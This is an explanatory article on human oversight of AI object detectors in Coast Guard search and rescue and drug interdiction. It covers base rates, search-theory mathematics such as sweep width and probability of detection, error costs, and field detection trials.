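# Human oversight of AI computer vision in maritime search and rescue and drug interdiction

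## The task at sea and the people who make the decisions

Computer vision is software that picks out objects in images. Coast guards, navies and border agencies use it to find people and boats in pictures from aircraft, drones, ships and satellites, because the sea is large, the objects are small and human observers tire. Its uses include search and rescue, which means finding and recovering people in distress, and drug interdiction, which means stopping a vessel that officers suspect of smuggling, normally by boarding it. Both depend on maritime domain awareness, which is knowing what vessels and people are at sea, where they are and what they are doing.

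The software at issue is the detector, which marks likely people, boats or other objects in an image and gives each mark a confidence score. Human oversight means that people check those marks before or during any action based on them. Whether it works depends on how often the detector errs and whether anyone later in the process is able to notice.

### One agency, two missions

The United States Coast Guard leads maritime search and rescue in US waters and drug interdiction on the high seas. *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), a study by the National Academies, the country's scientific advisory body, lists both among the 11 missions that the law gives the service. In fiscal year 2018, the Coast Guard responded to more than 15,000 search and rescue cases and saved 3,965 people in imminent danger. Its drug patrols have to cover about 6 million square miles.

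It makes sense for search and rescue and drug interdiction to share aircraft, because both missions begin with flying over water, finding something small on it and working out what it is. The same camera can show a speedboat or a life raft. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Coast Guard flies three types of fixed-wing aircraft and is fitting all of them with one mission system, which manages the sensors, including radar and a turret of daylight and infrared cameras. The National Academies committee expected the Coast Guard to share uncrewed systems (aircraft or vessels with no one aboard) across missions in the same way. A detector used with this equipment may therefore serve both missions, although the same mistake has very different consequences in each.

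### From camera to crew

On August 7, 2017, a Coast Guard patrol aircraft passed over a disabled sailboat in Pamlico Sound, North Carolina, while a man aboard waved for help. The U.S. Coast Guard's *First Coast Guard Minotaur Aircraft Conducts Search And Rescue* (2017) shows the image on the workstation of the mission system operator, the crew member who runs the sensors. The aircrew passed the boat's position to a helicopter crew, who took the man to a hospital. The account does not mention a computer vision detector. Adding one puts a step between the sensor and the operator that can change what the operator sees.

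The sensor comes first, and nobody later in the chain can judge what it did not record. Search theory covers how much water a search effectively covers, using measures such as sweep width and coverage factor. The detector comes next, in one of two arrangements. In the first, it draws boxes on a live picture that the operator still watches in full. The operator can reject a bad mark, perhaps after zooming in or asking for another pass, and has at least some chance of spotting a person the detector missed.

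Alternatively, the detector can run on the drone and send only its detections to human operators. Murray (2025), in *How the Coast Guard is making sense of data*, says the attraction is that detection happens on the remote craft with "no need to transmit data back first", and operators can "focus only on the most relevant contacts". Drones with such software have already flown from the Coast Guard's large patrol ships, the National Security Cutters.

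Radio links push designers the same way. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested a scheme for land searches in which a drone sends down only the 16 highest-scoring crops from each frame, and a larger model on the ground rescores them. The larger model can promote or demote a crop, but neither it nor a person looking at the same crops can find a hiker who is in none of the 16.

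Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) point out in *AegisBench* that an operator can see when a box is in the wrong place, but a frame with no boxes looks the same whether it is empty or the detector missed a person. They worked with land imagery, but the same problem arises over water. On 300 real night-time drone images, the detections in their test covered 2 of 759 people, so an operator who saw only the boxes would have taken the ground for empty.

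If the operator confirms a mark, the report goes to a watchstander, the person on duty in a command centre who assesses reports and sends boats and aircraft. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Command Center Operations* (2025), the instruction that governs these rooms, sets out four watch positions:

- a command duty officer, who represents the commander;
- an operations unit, which plans and runs the response;
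- a situation unit, which tracks activity in the area and monitors a shared operational picture;
- a communications unit, which monitors the radio.

The rooms are staffed around the clock, normally in watches of no more than 12 hours. At the local level, staff in the last three positions must stay at their posts, but outside normal hours the command duty officer need only be on the premises. So at night, the first person ashore to judge a report may have a location and a spoken description but no picture. That person can still ask for another look, and the command can decline to send anyone or refer the case up through the district and area centres.

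Recent policy gives this judgement more weight. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 037/26* (2026), a message to the whole service, replaced wording that staff "shall assume distress" with an instruction to evaluate each case on all its circumstances. It left the key determinations to operational commanders and their search and rescue mission coordinators. Shapiro (2026), in *Coast Guard begins modernizing search and rescue policy*, describes the wider update as the most significant in over three decades. The change concerns calls for help and does not cover detector marks. But because it removes a default that favoured treating a case as distress, the coordinator's evidence, including images, now counts for more.

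The crew makes the last check. A crew sent to a possible survivor can see that the object is a buoy and return, and a boarding team can search a vessel's hold and find only fish. In a 2015 exercise off Alaska, a helicopter crew used coordinates from an uncrewed aircraft to locate a simulated crash survivor, and a photograph in DVIDS's *Coast Guard participates in joint Arctic search and rescue exercise* (2015) shows a crew member searching with an infrared camera.

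These checks guard against false alarms more than misses. The operator, the watchstander and the crew can each catch a false alarm before it does its full damage, but a miss may go unchecked because nothing is flagged for them to look at.

### How a detector works

Detectors are trained on labelled images. People draw a box around every object of interest in thousands of pictures and name each object. A training program then adjusts the detector's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its boxes roughly match the human ones. Researchers keep some pictures back to test the detector.

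Ning and Vandewalle (2026), in *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search*, trained and tested detectors on public drone footage of people and objects at sea, labelled as person, boat, surfboard, wood or lifebuoy. They trained on 5,839 samples and tested on 843 from separate recordings. In one search scene, the person occupies a box of about 23 by 26 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide, or roughly one part in 3,200 of the picture. Shrinking the images to fit the detectors' input reduced that box to about 8 by 9 pixels.

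For each new image, the detector produces boxes, each with a class label and a score between 0 and 1. The score should not be read as a probability. Detectors distribute their scores differently, so 0.25 from one may not mean the same as 0.25 from another. Whoever sets up the system chooses a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it.

A detector's recall is the share of real targets that it marks, and its precision is the share of its marks that are real targets. A false alarm is a mark where there is no target. Suppose ten people appear in a set of images and the detector makes twelve marks, six of them on different people. Its recall is 60% and its precision is 50%, because it missed four people and raised six false alarms.

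Lowering the detection threshold finds more people but also marks more whitecaps, birds and driftwood. Venkat and Anjali tested a standard detector on mountain search images and found that a lower threshold raised the share of people found from 45.1% to 53.1% and nearly doubled false alarms, from 0.87 to 1.68 per frame. They had set the two thresholds using images from other locations, aiming for 0.5 and 1.0 false alarms per frame, but the detector produced about 1.7 times as many as intended at both settings. A threshold chosen for one stretch of coast may therefore be wrong for another.

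A general accuracy figure for detectors is not useful, because boats in a familiar harbour are much easier to detect than heads in the water. *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) reports precision of about 95% and recall of about 90% for boats in a single marina, after training on 220 labelled images of that marina. Ning and Vandewalle measured recall between 22% and 38% for people seen from drones, at a threshold of 0.25, with simulated dim light and blur in some of the tests.

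### Rare targets and the base rate

Precision depends on the base rate as well as the detector. The base rate is how common real targets are among everything the detector examines. More than half of Ning and Vandewalle's test samples contained a person, whereas on a real search almost every frame is empty water.

The results in *Sea-Scan* (2026) can illustrate how precision depends on how common vessels are, although its sensor is a fibre-optic cable and not a camera. On a test set of 454 vessel crossings and 454 stretches of noise, the system caught 444 of the vessels and raised 9 false alarms, giving a recall of 97.8%, a false-alarm rate of 1.98% and a precision of 98%. If only one event in a thousand were a vessel, 100,000 events would include 100 vessels. At the same recall and false-alarm rate, the system would catch about 98 of them and also flag about 1,980 of the 99,900 other events,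 so its precision would be under 5%.

In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f* (the share of empty cases that the system marks):

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. The same problem arises in screening for rare diseases, as *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) points out. A stricter threshold helps only up to a point, because it also discards real targets. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) works through this limit for the surveillance of people. The operator spends a long watch checking marks that are nearly all wrong, though one of them may be a person drowning.

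### What an image can settle

Detection means finding that something is there. Classification means identifying it as, for example, a person, a buoy, a fishing boat or a go-fast boat (a small, powerful speedboat that smugglers favour). Inferring intent means working out what the people aboard are doing and why.

With enough pixels, an image can distinguish a hull from a buoy because they look different. The classes in use cover only types of object. The thermal-camera contest in the *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (2026) had two classes, "vessel" and "navigational object". Neither it nor the five-class drone footage has a class for smuggling, and it is hard to see how anyone would build a sound one. Training needs labels, and a person looking at a picture of three men and six fuel drums in an open boat cannot tell whether they are running cocaine, selling fuel to a fishing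 fleet or fishing a long way from home. Labels could come from the results of boardings, but those would cover only the boats that officers had already chosen to board.

Images sometimes give fairly strong evidence of smuggling, as when a crew throws bales over the side, and Murray mentions work on software to detect contraband. Even then, the detector only classifies the bale, just as the label "go-fast boat, 0.91" only classifies the shape of a hull. A person has to infer the rest, usually with information from outside the image. The National Academies study describes interdiction as dependent on intelligence support and includes evidence retrieval among the purposes of a boarding.

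### What each error costs

In search and rescue, a miss is usually the more serious error because it can leave someone to die. False alarms also matter because they take up crews' time. The National Academies committee noted that a small boat station has two or three boats, and a crew inspecting driftwood is not available for the next call.

In drug interdiction, missing a smuggler's boat lets its cargo through. A false identification can lead armed officers to board an innocent crew's boat, possibly after gunfire, or lead to an air strike like those the United States has carried out against suspected drug boats. Officers who board a boat can at least discover the mistake while the crew is alive.

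One mark from one camera can amply justify a second look without coming close to justifying force. In elementary decision theory, if *p* is the probability that a mark is a real target, acting on it makes sense when *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from acting on a false alarm and *M* the harm from ignoring a real target. If abandoning a swimmer is 999 times as bad as a wasted pass, the aircraft should turn for any mark with a better than one in a thousand chance of being real. If killing an innocent crew is 99 times as bad as letting a drug cargo through, nobody should fire when the probability is below 99%. These weights are invented, and many people would set the second far higher or refuse to weigh lives against a cargo at all. The value of *p* must also account for the base rate of real targets, which a detector's score does not.

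The same image can fit either mission. An open boat with its engine stopped, several people aboard and no transponder signal could be carrying smugglers waiting for a pickup or a family whose motor has failed.

### In the loop and on the loop

A system has a human in the loop when it cannot act until a person approves. For example, if a cutter's drone marks a speedboat and the boarding team launches only on the commanding officer's order, the officer is in the loop.

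With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person who is watching intervenes. The National Academies committee imagined small drones that launch from a boat station with their search points loaded, fly straight to the area while the boat crew gets ready, and perhaps drop a flotation device or a radio. A watchstander who follows the video and can call the drones back is on the loop. Because the drones continue unless recalled, a distracted watchstander has the same effect as one who approves.

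Both terms apply to particular actions, so one system can mix them. A drone that transmits only its marks may have a human in the loop for every boat it reports, but discarding a frame is also an action, and no human approves it.

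## Search theory: how detection rates become chances of finding someone

When a search aircraft returns without a sighting, the planner ashore has to judge whether the person was somewhere else or the crew and detector missed them. Search theory provides the mathematics for that judgement by converting a searcher's performance into a chance of finding someone. Planners use the result to decide where to send aircraft next and when to stop searching. Overestimating a detector's performance makes both decisions worse.

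### From Koopman to SAROPS

The American mathematician Bernard Koopman developed the theory for the US Navy during the Second World War, when observers in patrol aircraft were looking for warships. Rescue services later adapted it. J. R. Frost based the U.S. Coast Guard's guide for planners, *The Theory of Search* (1996), mostly on Koopman's book *Search and Screening*. Rescue manuals use a simplified method derived from the theory, and Frost writes that the records of who developed this method and why they chose its assumptions seem to be lost.

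Countries now share the International Aeronautical and Maritime Search and Rescue Manual (IAMSAR), which the United Nations agencies for shipping and aviation publish together. The United States adds a national supplement, and the Coast Guard adds an addendum to that. In its February 2026 revision of the addendum, the Coast Guard deleted outdated instructional content and moved the current material to an online portal, so the addendum now explains less of the method.

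Software does most of the arithmetic. The Coast Guard's first planning program dates from 1974, and its successor, the Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System (SAROPS), has been in use since 2007. Kratzke, Stone and Frost (2019) explain how it works in *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System*. For each account of what may have happened, the program simulates between 2,500 and 10,000 paths the missing object could have taken, based on where it may have got into trouble and how wind and current would carry it. Each path has a probability, and together the paths make a map of where the object is likely to be.

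Planners then compare possible searches by their probability of success, a common yardstick for maritime search plans according to Esmaeilpour et al., in *Toward blackbox optimization for maritime search and rescue*:

probability of success = probability of containment × probability of detection

The probability of containment is the chance that the object is in the search area. If it isn't, even a very good detector will not find it. The probability of detection (POD) is the chance that the search finds the object if it is there.

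### Sweep width and coverage factor

Suppose an aircraft flies a long straight track past a life raft. The lateral range *x* is the sideways distance between the track and the raft at their closest. The lateral range curve *p*(*x*) gives the chance that the searcher detects the raft at each such distance. Sweep width *W* is the area under that curve, counting both sides of the track:

*W* = ∫ *p*(*x*) d*x*

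Sweep width is expressed as a distance. A sensor that finds everything within 0.1 nautical miles on either side of its track, and nothing beyond, has a sweep width of 0.2 nautical miles. A sensor that finds half of everything within 0.2 nautical miles on either side, and nothing beyond, has the same sweep width. If rafts were scattered evenly over a large sea, the two sensors would find the same number per hour on average when moving at the same speed.

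The sweep width of a camera or detector depends on the object and the conditions, so the same crew has a much smaller sweep width for a swimmer in whitecaps than for a raft in calm water. Researchers measure sweep width at sea. Starting in 1978, the U.S. Coast Guard R&D Center had boat and aircraft crews search for anchored rafts and small boats, and worked out the lateral range of each target they found or missed. *FY26 Research Program Portfolio* (Arsenault, 2026) describes a Coast Guard plan, running to 2030, to check calculated curves against measured ones for sensors with AI detection.

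Multiplying sweep width by the length of track *L* gives the area that the searcher effectively sweeps. Dividing by the size of the search area *A* gives the coverage factor:

*C* = *WL* / *A*

*From Forecast to Action* (2025), a study of drones that recover drifting ocean instruments, uses the term differently. It defines *C* as the ratio of a drone's effective detection radius to a maximum radius of 600 metres, so its values are not comparable with those in a Coast Guard search plan.

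### The random-search formula

The simplest link between coverage and the chance of finding someone is Koopman's random-search formula:

POD = 1 − e^(−*C*)

It rests on three assumptions:

- the object is motionless and equally likely to be anywhere in the area;
- the searcher's path is random, in the sense that its different parts fall independently of one another;
- the searcher always detects the object within *W*/2 of the path and never detects it farther away.

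The formula can be derived by dividing the track into *n* equal pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of *WL*/*n*, so the chance of missing the object on that piece is 1 − *WL*/(*nA*). Because the pieces are independent, the chance of missing it on all of them is the *n*th power of that number. As *n* grows, this approaches e^(−*WL*/*A*), or e^(−*C*), so the chance of at least one detection approaches 1 − e^(−*C*). The third assumption matters little because the formula depends only on the area under the lateral range curve, so it holds for almost any plausible curve with the same sweep width.

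For example, an aircraft that searches 100 square nautical miles for one hour at 90 knots flies 90 nautical miles of track. With a sweep width of 0.2 nautical miles, it effectively sweeps 18 square nautical miles, so the coverage factor is 0.18 and the POD is 16.5%. If a detector raises the sweep width to 0.4 nautical miles, the coverage factor doubles to 0.36 and the POD rises to 30.2%.

The chance does not quite double because some of the extra sweeping falls on water the aircraft has already covered. To reach a POD of 70%, the aircraft would need about 6.7 hours at the smaller sweep width and 3.3 hours at the larger one. If there is a 60% chance that the person is in the area, the one-hour search has a probability of success of about 10% at the smaller sweep width and 18% at the larger one.

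Even these figures hold only if the aircraft spends the whole hour searching. SAROPS counts only 85% of the time on scene as search time, to allow for manoeuvring and checking sightings, which lowers the two PODs to 14.2% and 26.4%.

Real crews fly parallel, evenly spaced tracks, which should do better than a random path. How much better depends on the shape of the lateral range curve:

| Sensor and search pattern | POD at *C* = 0.5 | POD at *C* = 1 | POD at *C* = 2 |
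|---|---|---|---|
| Finds everything in a fixed strip, parallel tracks | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Finds half of everything in a strip twice as wide, parallel tracks | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| Koopman's model of the human eye, parallel tracks | 47% | 79% | 99% |
| Any of these sensors, random path | 39% | 63% | 86% |

Koopman's model of the eye is called the inverse cube model because the chance of a sighting at each glimpse falls with the cube of the distance. He derived it from the geometry of seeing a warship's wake from the air. Rescue planners relied on it for about 50 years. Frost points out in the U.S. Coast Guard guide that nobody had confirmed it for any situation and that three of its four basic assumptions are false in search and rescue. Frost found it surprisingly good for fairly large objects in ideal conditions, but too optimistic for small objects or poor conditions.

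The random formula is arguably the better choice even when the tracks on the chart are perfectly parallel, because the person's drift is not known exactly and the tracks are therefore not evenly spaced relative to the person. Frost's rule is to switch to the random formula once the typical error in relative position is as large as the sweep width. Searches for people in the water will often meet that condition because their sweep widths are small. Reaching a POD of 79% takes a coverage factor of 1 under the inverse cube model and 1.56 under random search, which means 56% more flying.

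### Where a detector enters the formula

For a camera that looks straight down, the sweep width is the detector's recall multiplied by the width of the strip the camera films. If the strip is 0.5 nautical miles wide and the detector finds 80% of the people in it, wherever they are in the strip, the sweep width is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 nautical miles.

The 80% here must be the chance of detecting a person at least once during a pass. Benchmarks usually report recall per image, and a person may stay in view for many frames. If each frame were an independent chance, a detector with 30% recall per frame would find 97% of people who stayed in view for ten frames. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a head that is too small and dark to detect in the first frame is probably still undetectable in the tenth. The real figure is somewhere between 30% and 97%, and it can't be narrowed down from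 the benchmark score alone.

Search theory also counts a detection only when the searcher recognises the object. If the detector draws a box around a swimmer but the operator dismisses the swimmer as a buoy, that counts as a miss, so the formula should use the performance of the detector and operator together.

In *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment*, Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues (2025) included a detector's performance in this mathematics and tested the resulting system, though on land. Their drone starts with a map of where people might be. As it flies, it adds up its chances of having detected someone at each point and reduces the probability there by the same exponential rule as in the random-search formula. The modelled chance of detection depends on how well the detector performs at different flight heights. The drone steers towards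 the places with the most remaining probability.

In a trial with 78 volunteers on Učka mountain in Croatia, the researchers found that the detection model matched the real results well. This is encouraging evidence that a detector with a measured detection rate can support a usable search model. But they had trained the detector partly on images from an earlier experiment on the same mountain, and a detector moved from one sea to another would not have that advantage. A wrong detection rate also does more harm in this design, because the drone steers by its own estimate of what it has already searched. If that estimate is too high, the drone will leave an area early without needing a planner's approval.

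### When a search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search is evidence that the person is elsewhere, and the strength of that evidence depends on the POD. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If *q* is the chance that the area held the person before the search and *d* is the POD, then the chance after an unsuccessful search is:

*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*)

The numerator is the chance that the person was there and the search missed them. The denominator is the chance that the search would find nothing for any reason.

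For example, a search might find nothing in an area that had a 60% chance of holding the person. If the probability of detection (POD) was 70%, the chance that the person is there is now 0.18 / 0.58, or 31%. If the POD was really 40%, the chance is 0.36 / 0.76, or 47%.

Suppose the other 40% was split equally between two neighbouring areas of the same size. A planner who believes the 70% figure now puts each neighbour at 34% and the original area at 31%, and so sends the aircraft to one of the neighbours. With the true figure, the original area is still at 47% and each neighbour at 26%. A second search with a real POD of 40% would have a 19% chance of success in the original area and an 11% chance in a neighbouring one, so overstating the detector's performance nearly halves the chance of finding the person on that flight.

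(The 1996 guide leaves out the division, so the 60% would fall to 18% instead of 31%. SAROPS includes it. Either method ranks the areas in the same order, provided the planner does not mix them.)

Overestimating the sweep width can do harm before take-off, because planners use it to space the search tracks. If they assume a sweep width of 0.4 nautical miles and want a coverage factor of 1, they set the tracks 0.4 nautical miles apart. If the true sweep width is 0.2 nautical miles, the coverage factor is only 0.5. Under the inverse cube model, they expect a probability of detection (POD) of 79% but get 47%, and they then use the 79% to rule out the area.

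Overestimating the probability of detection (POD) can also end a search too early. The Coast Guard guide recommends tracking the cumulative probability of success, partly to judge whether to continue. Suppose the person is in the area and planners run three independent searches. If each has a POD of 70%, the chance that all three miss the person is 2.7%. If each has a POD of 40%, it is 21.6%, eight times as high. A planner who trusts the 70% figure when the true POD is 40% will reasonably conclude after three failed searches that the person was never there or has sunk.

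Using one POD for every kind of object causes a further error. SAROPS lets planners assign separate probabilities to different objects, such as a person in a raft and a person in the water, and it uses a different lateral range curve for each. Suppose these two are equally likely, and a search has a POD of 80% for the raft and 20% for the person in the water. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the person is in the water rises from 50% to 80%. A planner who used the detector's raft figure for both would still put that chance at 50%, and might keep searching where the wind would have blown a raft.

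### The operator and the detector together

Suppose a detector has 90% recall and an operator must approve its marks. The operator confirms 80% of the marks that really are people and wrongly rejects the rest. Out of 100 people, the detector marks 90 and the operator confirms 72, so recall falls from 90% to 72%. For a strip 0.5 nautical miles wide, the sweep width falls from 0.45 to 0.36 nautical miles. In the earlier one-hour search, the POD would fall from 33% to 28%.

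The operator can raise the total by also searching the full picture without the detector's help. Of the 28 people still missing, the operator has already looked at 18 and rejected them, so a further search mainly helps with the ten whom the detector never marked. If an unaided operator finds half of all people, finding five of those ten brings the total to 77%. That is probably generous, because those ten are likely to be the hard cases. Applying the same rate to all 28 would give 86%, which is too high because it ignores the operator's earlier rejection of the 18.

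The detector and the human operator tend to miss the same people, since much of what makes a person hard for software to see also makes them hard for a human to see. Suppose half the people in the water are easy to spot, with bright lifejackets on calm water, and half are dark heads among whitecaps. The detector finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. An operator watching the same video finds 80% and 20%, or 50% overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss a given person 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5). But they both miss 2% of the easy people and 56% of the hard ones, which averages 29%. Together they find 71% of people, rather than the 80% expected if their misses were independent.

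That calculation is still optimistic because it treats the detector and the operator as independent within each group. They share a camera, so glare or blur can cause both to miss the same person. The operator may also look less closely at a frame because the detector has marked nothing in it. A crew member looking out of the aircraft window would probably be a better backup than a second person watching the same screen.

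Repeated passes have the same weakness. According to Kratzke and colleagues, SAROPS treats each leg of a search as an independent chance to detect the object, and multiplies the chances of missing it across legs and aircraft. Under that assumption, three passes with the detector above would find 94% of people, but the figure drops to 83% when the easy and hard groups are calculated separately. The program's separate curves for rafts and swimmers reduce this error, but two swimmers can differ as much in how easy they are to detect as a raft and a swimmer do.

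### From false alarms per frame to false alarms per hour

Researchers often report false alarms per image, while an operator experiences them by the hour. The conversion is:

false alarms per hour = false alarms per frame × frames per second × 3,600

A detector that raises one false alarm in every 100 frames produces 1,080 false alarms an hour at 30 frames per second. If the operator needs 20 seconds to check each one, checking the alarms from one hour of video takes six hours. The detector that Venkat and Anjali tested on mountain images, at 0.87 false alarms per frame, would produce more than 3,000 an hour even at one frame per second.

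Software can reduce the load by treating boxes on the same object in successive frames as one alert. If a typical false alarm lasts one second, or 30 frames, the 1,080 boxes become 36 alerts and checking them takes 12 minutes. The software can also ignore anything that does not appear in several frames in a row. This removes flickers of sunlight, but it can also remove a swimmer who is visible only briefly between waves. At 30% recall per frame, the chance of marking the swimmer in three given consecutive frames would be under 3% if the frames were independent.

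Each detour to check an alert takes time away from the search. The detector in the earlier example doubled the sweep width from 0.2 to 0.4 nautical miles and raised the POD from 16.5% to 30.2%. If it also caused ten three-minute detours an hour, the aircraft would lose half its search track. The coverage factor would fall back to 0.18 and the POD to 16.5%, cancelling the improvement. The Coast Guard's 15% allowance for sightings and manoeuvring would be far too small for such a system.

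Simulations can leave out this effect. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling of Man Overboard incident* (2026) reports 69,120 simulated runs for each combination of search method and detection method, with detectors of varying quality. The simulation has no false positives, so the drones lose no time checking whitecaps. Its results are better evidence about which flight pattern to choose than about how many people a real detector would help to find.

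### A thousand boats and ten smugglers

The same arithmetic applies in interdiction to boats and the people aboard them. A detector cannot label a boat as smuggling, so a hypothetical screening system combines the detector's "go-fast boat" label with the boat's speed, its heading and the lack of a transponder signal. The system examines 1,000 boats, 10 of them smuggling. It flags 90% of the smugglers and 5% of the innocent boats.

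Suppose 10 of 1,000 boats are smuggling drugs, and a system is 90% sensitive and 95% specific. It flags 9 of the 10 smugglers and 5% of the other 990 boats, or about 50. Only roughly one in six or seven of the 59 flagged boats is a smuggler, so the system is wrong about most of the crews it picks out. These rates are invented, and the share of real boardings that find no drugs would have to come from boarding records.

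If only one boat in 1,000 were smuggling, the same system would flag about 50 innocent boats for at most one smuggler. If intelligence had already narrowed the search to a group in which one boat in five was smuggling, the system would flag 180 smuggling boats and 40 innocent ones per 1,000, a precision of 82%. Most of that improvement comes from the intelligence. An officer who sees the same label in all three cases could not tell them apart without knowing how the boats were chosen for examination.

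### Choosing a threshold by the cost of errors

There are two standard ways to set a detection threshold.

One way to set a detector's cutoff is to fix the number of false alarms the operator can handle, then detect as many targets as possible within that limit. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, shows that the best rule is to mark an object when the likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff. This ratio is how much more probable the sensor reading is with a real target than without one. *Sensing Capacity for Integrated Sensing and Communication Systems in Low-Altitude Economy* (2024) applies the lemma to detecting drones by radio. If a camera records 30 frames per second and an operator can check 60 alerts an hour, the limit is one false alert per 1,800 frames.

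The other way is to put a cost on each error. With base rate *b*, recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f*, harm *M* from a miss and harm *F* from a false alarm, the average cost per object is:

*b*(1 − *r*)*M* + (1 − *b*)*fF*

The rule that minimizes expected harm is again a likelihood-ratio cutoff, now equal to (1 − *b*)*F* / (*bM*). The cutoff is higher when targets are rarer or false alarms are more harmful, and lower when misses are more harmful.

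Suppose the system's loose setting has the 90% recall and 5% false-alarm rate given above, and a strict setting has 60% recall and a 0.5% false-alarm rate. Among 1,000 objects with 10 real targets, the loose setting produces 1 miss and about 50 false alarms, while the strict setting produces 4 misses and about 5 false alarms. The loose setting is better if a miss is more than about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

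A search for swimmers easily meets that condition, since a false alarm wastes only one pass. Neither setting is good enough for a strike on a suspected drug boat, since even the strict one flags about 5 innocent boats for every 6 smugglers. If an agency sets a threshold for second looks and then lets the same marks count as grounds for force, false alarms become more harmful but the threshold stays the same.

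The cost method needs numbers that nobody knows with much confidence, especially the base rate and the harm from each error. A fixed limit on false alarms is easier to use, but choosing one implicitly makes the same judgement about how to weigh the two kinds of error. If the limit is based on the number of operators on watch, the number of swimmers the system is allowed to miss depends on staffing.

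### What a second source adds

Officers can look for confirmation before acting. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds. The screening system flags 90% of smugglers and 5% of innocent boats, so each flag multiplies the odds of smuggling by 18. The odds start at 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. One flag raises them to 18 to 99, about a 15% chance.

If a second source has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first, a flag from both multiplies the odds of smuggling by 18 again, which raises the chance to 77%. About 8 smugglers and 2 or 3 innocent boats remain on the list. However, requiring both sources to agree lowers recall from 90% to 81%. In search and rescue, that loss would usually outweigh the benefit of fewer false alarms, and it would make more sense to send help when either source reports a person.

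The benefit shrinks quickly if the sources make the same mistakes. Suppose the second source is an infrared camera on the same aircraft, and it also flags half of the innocent boats that the first source flagged, because they are fast, open and without a transponder. The list then holds about 8 smugglers and 25 innocent boats, so the chance that a flagged boat is smuggling is only about 25%. A tip from an informant or an intercepted call would be more useful because it can be wrong for different reasons, unless it is why the aircraft was there.

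Three fully independent sources of this quality would bring the chance to 98.3%, which is still below the 99% required before anyone fired in the earlier example.

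## Trials at sea: how well lookouts, sensors and detectors perform

The most direct way to measure a sweep width is to put objects in the sea, send out crews who don't know where the objects are, and count how many they miss. The US Coast Guard has run trials like this with human lookouts since 1978.

### Counting the misses

Before the controlled trials, researchers relied mostly on what crews reported seeing. Richardson's *Empirical Sweep Width Analysis (Air to Surface)* used 3,861 reports of vessels sighted from the air. He calculated how far each vessel lay to the side of the aircraft's track and sorted the results by vessel size, altitude, visibility, wind, swell and cloud cover. He used the results to produce a revised sweep width table, with corrections for whitecaps and cloud.

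Sighting reports are limited because nobody files one for a boat they didn't see. Suppose crews report ten boats at half a mile and five at one mile. If equal numbers of boats passed at each distance, a boat at one mile was half as likely to be seen. But the reports would be the same whether ten boats or a hundred passed at each distance, so the chance of seeing a boat at half a mile could have been 100% or 10%. The reports therefore give the shape of the lateral range curve but not its height, and sweep width depends on both.

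In a controlled trial, the testers know what the crew missed. *Analysis of Visual Detection Performance (Fall 1978 Experiment)*, by Edwards, Mazour and colleagues, describes the first in a series of such trials by the Coast Guard. The trial ran in Block Island Sound, off Rhode Island, from September 11 to October 6, 1978, and was meant to improve the guidance for planners in the national search and rescue manual. The second report in the series, *Analysis of Visual Detection Performance for 16-Foot Boat and Life Raft Targets*, also by Edwards, Mazour and colleagues, covers two of the objects that rescue crews most often look for.

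The testers draw the lateral range curve by calculating the share of targets detected in each band of sideways distance from the track. Suppose lookouts find 60% of the manikins within 0.05 nautical miles of the track, 30% between 0.05 and 0.1, 10% between 0.1 and 0.15, and none farther out. The sweep width includes both sides of the track, so it is 2 × 0.05 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.1 nautical miles.

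Trials need many passes to measure a detection rate precisely. If a crew detects 16 targets out of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. With 160 out of 200, it narrows to between 74% and 85%. Three kinds of target, three sea states and five distance bands make 45 combinations, so even 20 passes for each would total 900. Trials usually collect the least data in rough weather because it keeps the test boats in harbour.

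### Swimmers, rafts and small boats

Robe, who headed search and rescue research at the Coast Guard's Research and Development Center from 1984 to 1996, put sweep width tables based on these experiments into the national manual. He also extended them to radar and night-vision goggles. In the goggle trials, crews in helicopters and 41-foot boats searched at night for simulated people in the water, life rafts, small white boats and lifejacket strobe lights.

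The international IAMSAR manual has similar tables. The values below are its planning figures for lookouts on merchant ships when visibility is 10 nautical miles. The last column gives the length of track needed to search 100 square nautical miles at a coverage factor of 1.

| Object | Sweep width (nautical miles) | Track needed (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the water | 0.6 | 167 |
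| Boat under 17 feet long | 1.9 | 53 |
| Four-person life raft | 4.2 | 24 |

At 15 knots, searching for the raft takes about 1.6 hours and searching for the swimmer takes about 11. A detection rate for rafts is therefore a very poor guide to the rate for swimmers, and a company that advertises one figure for "targets" at sea leaves out the most important detail, the type of target.

For a helicopter at 500 feet searching for a person in the water, the manual gives a sweep width of only 0.1 nautical miles. The helicopter makes up for this with speed, effectively sweeping 9 square nautical miles an hour at 90 knots, the same as the ship at 15 knots. Planners can multiply the sweep width for low-flying aircraft by four if they know the person is wearing a lifejacket.

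Weather can cancel that gain. For swimmers, rafts and small boats, planners halve the sweep width once the wind passes 15 knots or the seas pass 3 feet, and cut it to a quarter above 25 knots or 5 feet. They take off another 10% if the crew is excessively tired. That correction seems small, and it's hard to see how one number could cover both a crew finishing its first flight and one on its third day of searching.

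### Pigeons as detectors

In the late 1970s, the US Navy's ocean research laboratory in Hawaii began testing pigeons as detectors with the Coast Guard. Project Sea Hunt trained the birds to peck a key when they saw orange, red or yellow, the usual colours of lifejackets and rafts. Three pigeons rode in a chamber under a helicopter, each facing a different part of the horizon. When one pecked, a signal in the cockpit showed the pilots which way to turn, and the crew looked for themselves.

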